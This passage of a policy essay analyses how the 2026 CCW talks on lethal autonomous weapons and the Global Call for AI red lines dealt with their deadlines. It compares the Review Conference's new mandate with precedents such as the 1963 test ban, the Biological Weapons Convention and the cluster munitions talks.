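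The group's mandate covered only "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Even if the group kept to schedule, it would therefore deliver only elements of a treaty in the year the appeal had set for completing one.

In the mandate, members also asked the GGE to finish earlier, preferably before the end of 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a statement by the group's Dutch chair. The group missed that date without consequence and used its remaining ten days of meetings, from 2 to 6 March 2026 and in the week that ended on 4 September. At the start of that last week, In den Bosch told delegates that their time "has effectively run its course", according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). They adopted the report on the final night.

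The GGE ignored the deadline it could miss without consequence but met the one at which its mandate expired. In 2021 it had missed a deadline at the end of an earlier mandate, as Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* recounts, and that year's Review Conference renewed its mandate anyway. A second such failure would have been more embarrassing, since by 2026 the General Assembly had voted on the subject three times and begun its own consultations.

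Governments gave up some content to reach agreement. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants in consultations early in 2026 had already complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. After the adoption, France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and technical standards for testing. The United States also said the group had run out of time to address reviews of modified weapons.

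The approaching deadline seems to have led more governments to state their support publicly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70, 66 of them parties to the CCW. These counts come from campaigners, but they are based on public statements that anyone can check.

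The deadline was not backed by a believable threat to take the talks elsewhere. At the preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, South Africa demanded a clear mandate to negotiate but in the same speech warned against moving the talks outside the convention. France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards whatever could command consensus. Russia could infer from speeches like these that the talks would probably stay in the convention even if it blocked negotiations.

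### What the Review Conference decided

Governments came to Geneva on 16 November with very different timetables. The table compares three proposals with the decision they adopted. The details come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the conference's documents. The last column shows each plan's total meeting days, calculated as days per year times the number of years it allows.

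| Plan | What the GGE would write | Due | Meeting days before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 30 |
| Austria, Brazil and five others | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on the subject | A new protocol | 2028 | 30 |
| Adopted decision | An instrument "without prejudging its nature" | 2028 | 20 |

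The decision combines Schialer's deadline with the number of days per year in the American proposal, so the GGE has less meeting time than any of the proposals would have given it. Money can hardly be the reason, since the conference estimated that ten days of meetings would cost only $348,700.

Under the final document, the GGE will examine how existing IHL applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help states implement it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its 2028 report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so each member keeps its veto over the instrument's legal form, which the conference left undecided.

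Still, the new mandate goes further than the old ones. In 2021, members told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, and in 2026 for the instrument itself. The conference also endorsed the elements that the group had agreed in September. But the move from "measures" to "an instrument" took five years, and the 2026 decision uses the same verb as the 2021 mandate, "elaborate".

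On the last night, the deadline put more pressure on the treaty's supporters than on its opponents. To win over Russia and the United States, the supporters gave up even a compromise "with the presumption of a protocol", Løvold reports. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, so he could leave without an agreement. The supporters had spent three years describing this conference as the moment of decision, and without an agreement they would not have had even a mandate for further talks.

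Diplomats disagreed about how much blame the United States deserved. Løvold groups it with Russia, but delegates told the Guardian that the Americans were looking for a consensus while Russia was filibustering, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate. The American working paper of 4 November argued that a non-binding text would be easier to update and would need no ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. A delegation with that position could work toward a consensus and still reject any binding text.

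The dispute with Russia also damaged the rest of the conference. Members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working. On the final day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of several non-member countries.

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but saw the number of governments in favour as a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots' count halfway through the week, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is close to the 100 that reporters gave. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told ABC News that the decision was "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to set another date.

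### The Global Call's deadline

The Global Call's deadline had even less formal backing. No mandate expires at the end of 2026, no conference has to report on AI red lines by then, and governments will not lose a forum if they miss the date. The campaigners chose the date themselves and then looked for meetings at which governments might act on it.

The first was the AI summit in Delhi in February, where the organisers had hoped governments would endorse some initial red lines. The summit ended with a voluntary declaration on subjects such as access to AI, economic growth, skills and security, and did not prohibit anything.

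The UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July was supposed to take up a fuller set of red lines, but it could not have adopted one. The General Assembly resolution that created the dialogue asks its co-chairs to summarise the discussions and look for common understandings that can feed into a later review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement from 2024. The dialogue is therefore better suited to collecting support for a red line than to agreeing on one.

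By early December the General Assembly had apparently not invited negotiations, and no group of willing governments had launched them. This seems likely because in September the organisers CeSIA and The Future Society were still asking governments to begin by agreeing on a common threshold for self-improving AI, which is only one of the subjects on the original list.

In 2026, governments did more about dangerous AI at home, through the bills in the US Congress and the European Commission's new power to issue fines, than they did together. None of this can be traced to the Global Call, but it shows that legislators were willing to act on the same dangers when the rules applied only within their own borders.

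The two leading AI powers came closest to a response during the week of the Review Conference, when, according to the American delegation, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons.

Comparing the two deadlines is a little unfair to the Global Call, which had 15 months, while the weapons appeal had three years and a group of diplomats already at work. A campaign with no negotiating forum might also set an impossible date to draw attention to the subject. But the weapons deadline produced results because a mandate was expiring, and governments have not yet given anyone a mandate on AI red lines.

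### What earlier partial agreements led to

The eleven guiding principles of 2019 are the oldest agreed text on autonomous weapons. They affirm, among other things, that IHL applies fully to these weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review new weapons and assess the risk that terrorists will acquire them. The principles are not binding, and in seven years they have not led to binding rules.

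The principles have influenced later drafts somewhat. The statement that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine reappears in the GGE's 2026 report, and India told the September meeting that the new elements "build upon and concretize" the principles. But they did not relieve the pressure for a treaty, which grew after 2019 as the ICRC, and then the General Assembly, took up the subject.

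The 2026 elements could meet the same fate. They are an agreed text without a mandate to negotiate, and according to a UN transcript, In den Bosch at one point considered attaching them to the group's report, as an earlier report had carried the guiding principles. But the elements are more detailed than the principles, and the GGE now has instructions to turn them into an instrument.

Instructions of that kind have an encouraging precedent. In December 2002, CCW members agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, and left its legal status open. Within a year they settled on a binding protocol, which the United States, Russia, China and India all joined. The Guardian, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, overlooked this 2003 protocol when it wrote that the CCW has made no new law regulating weapons for 30 years.

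However, that mandate included the word "negotiate", and clearing up after a war doesn't require any state to give up a weapon. The CCW's later talks on cluster munitions are a closer parallel. From 2007, its members spent four years working on a text that major users could accept, and by 2011 they had a draft that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 governments rejected it. Most had already joined the full ban negotiated outside the CCW, and they thought the weaker text would make newer cluster munitions look legitimate. Their rejection protected the full ban but left the major users with no specific limits on cluster munitions.

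Political declarations have led to binding rules when governments used them to promise a treaty. In February 2007, 46 countries declared in Oslo that they would conclude a ban on cluster munitions by the end of 2008, and they adopted it seven months early. The declaration served partly as a self-imposed deadline, and a signatory that later stayed away would have broken its commitment.

In 2023 the United States launched a declaration of good practice on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 governments have endorsed. It may well have improved how some armed forces test their systems, but it has not brought the United States any closer to a treaty. A government that already follows good practice can cite that as a reason it needs no new law. The pledges that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 have a similar weakness, though several American legislators have since proposed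 making parts of them compulsory.

Governments could instead agree on one red line and leave the rest. The history of nuclear testing shows how this can go wrong. After public alarm in the 1950s over radioactive fallout, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They still allowed tests underground. The treaty's preamble promised further negotiations to end all testing, but fallout had been the main reason for the alarm. The two superpowers went on to carry out more than a thousand underground tests, and governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996.

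Biological weapons are a better example. In the late 1960s governments were discussing biological and chemical weapons together, until Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first because agreement on them would be easier. Critics worried that chemical weapons would then be forgotten, so the 1972 convention obliged its members to continue negotiating in good faith on a chemical ban. Reaching one took another 21 years, but the resulting treaty was stronger than the first and included inspections.

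Partial agreements have sometimes led to binding rules, and the more successful ones usually included a promise about the next step. The promise wasn't always enough, as the test ban shows. It also mattered whether the partial agreement had removed the part of the problem that most alarmed the public. There are only a few cases, and governments already moving towards a treaty may have been more willing to make such promises.

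### Accepting a partial result or holding out

The best argument for accepting the November mandate is that each agreed text has narrowed the next dispute. Governments spent years arguing about what an autonomous weapon is, and the GGE now has a description that they all accepted. The countries with the most advanced weapons are still taking part in the talks. Switzerland, which wants a binding instrument, said in September that it could accept a combination of binding and political elements. Such an arrangement might let the United States join part of the result. On this view, supporters also lose little by waiting, because they can leave the talks in 2028 with a better text than they have now.

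If this argument is right, the GGE should make visible progress in 2027. It meets from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and its chair reports to the convention's members at their meeting from 10 to 12 November. By then the group should have settled some of the subjects that both France and the United States say need more time, such as when a software change requires a new legal review. At least one cautious government should also have moved towards a binding text. France is the most likely to do so, given its openness to a negotiating mandate in September, while a move by the UK, Germany or Japan would be more surprising.

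Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* argued for holding out in 2023, when members were adopting the previous mandate. It said that after ten years of discussion, anything short of a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument was "not a meaningful advancement of work". Austria argued similarly in September 2026, warning that another mandate only to discuss would not resolve the open issues. Panama doubted that the group was worth its cost without a mandate to negotiate, and suggested cutting its meetings to five days a year if it continued as before.

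The strongest part of this case concerns incentives. Every time the majority accepts a weaker text at the last minute, opponents learn that they can block until then without losing anything. Meanwhile, armies keep buying the weapons. Delay also helps anyone who wants the guiding principles and the elements to become the only law by default. Bonnie Docherty, who took part in the negotiations on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, so the work itself doesn't require another two years.

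Those who favour holding out would expect 2027 to look like 2022 and 2024. They would expect the March session to open with a dispute over procedure or observers. Delegations would then argue over whether "elaborate" allows them to draft in treaty language, as they argued over "shall" and "should" last September. The prohibition on unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC says had broad support before it disappeared, would stay out of the text. In the autumn, some governments would begin asking the General Assembly to open its own negotiations.

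The record so far favours this second set of predictions. But holding out would have worked in November only if enough governments had been prepared to leave, and several of the treaty's supporters had said publicly that they weren't. Refusing the weak mandate would have ended the GGE without starting anything else. The supporters' mistake came earlier, when they approached a deadline without an alternative ready. They could correct it in 2027 by drafting a General Assembly resolution that opens negotiations on a fixed date in 2028 unless the GGE has recommended a binding protocol by then. The resolution would need only a majority to pass. Russia would lose nothing immediately, but for the first time it would know that another veto would trigger negotiations in the General Assembly.

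No weak text on AI red lines exists yet for anyone to accept or refuse. The most plausible partial result is a rule on AI and biological weapons, since existing treaties support it and Trump has offered to lead an effort against such weapons. People who favour partial agreements would expect governments that agreed on this rule to use the same testers and reporting channels for self-replication. Those who favour holding out would expect governments to announce that they had dealt with AI risk, and public concern to fade as it did over nuclear testing. If governments do start drafting such a rule in 2027, an important clause would be one like that in the Biological Weapons Convention, obliging them to keep negotiating the other red lines, preferably by a set date.
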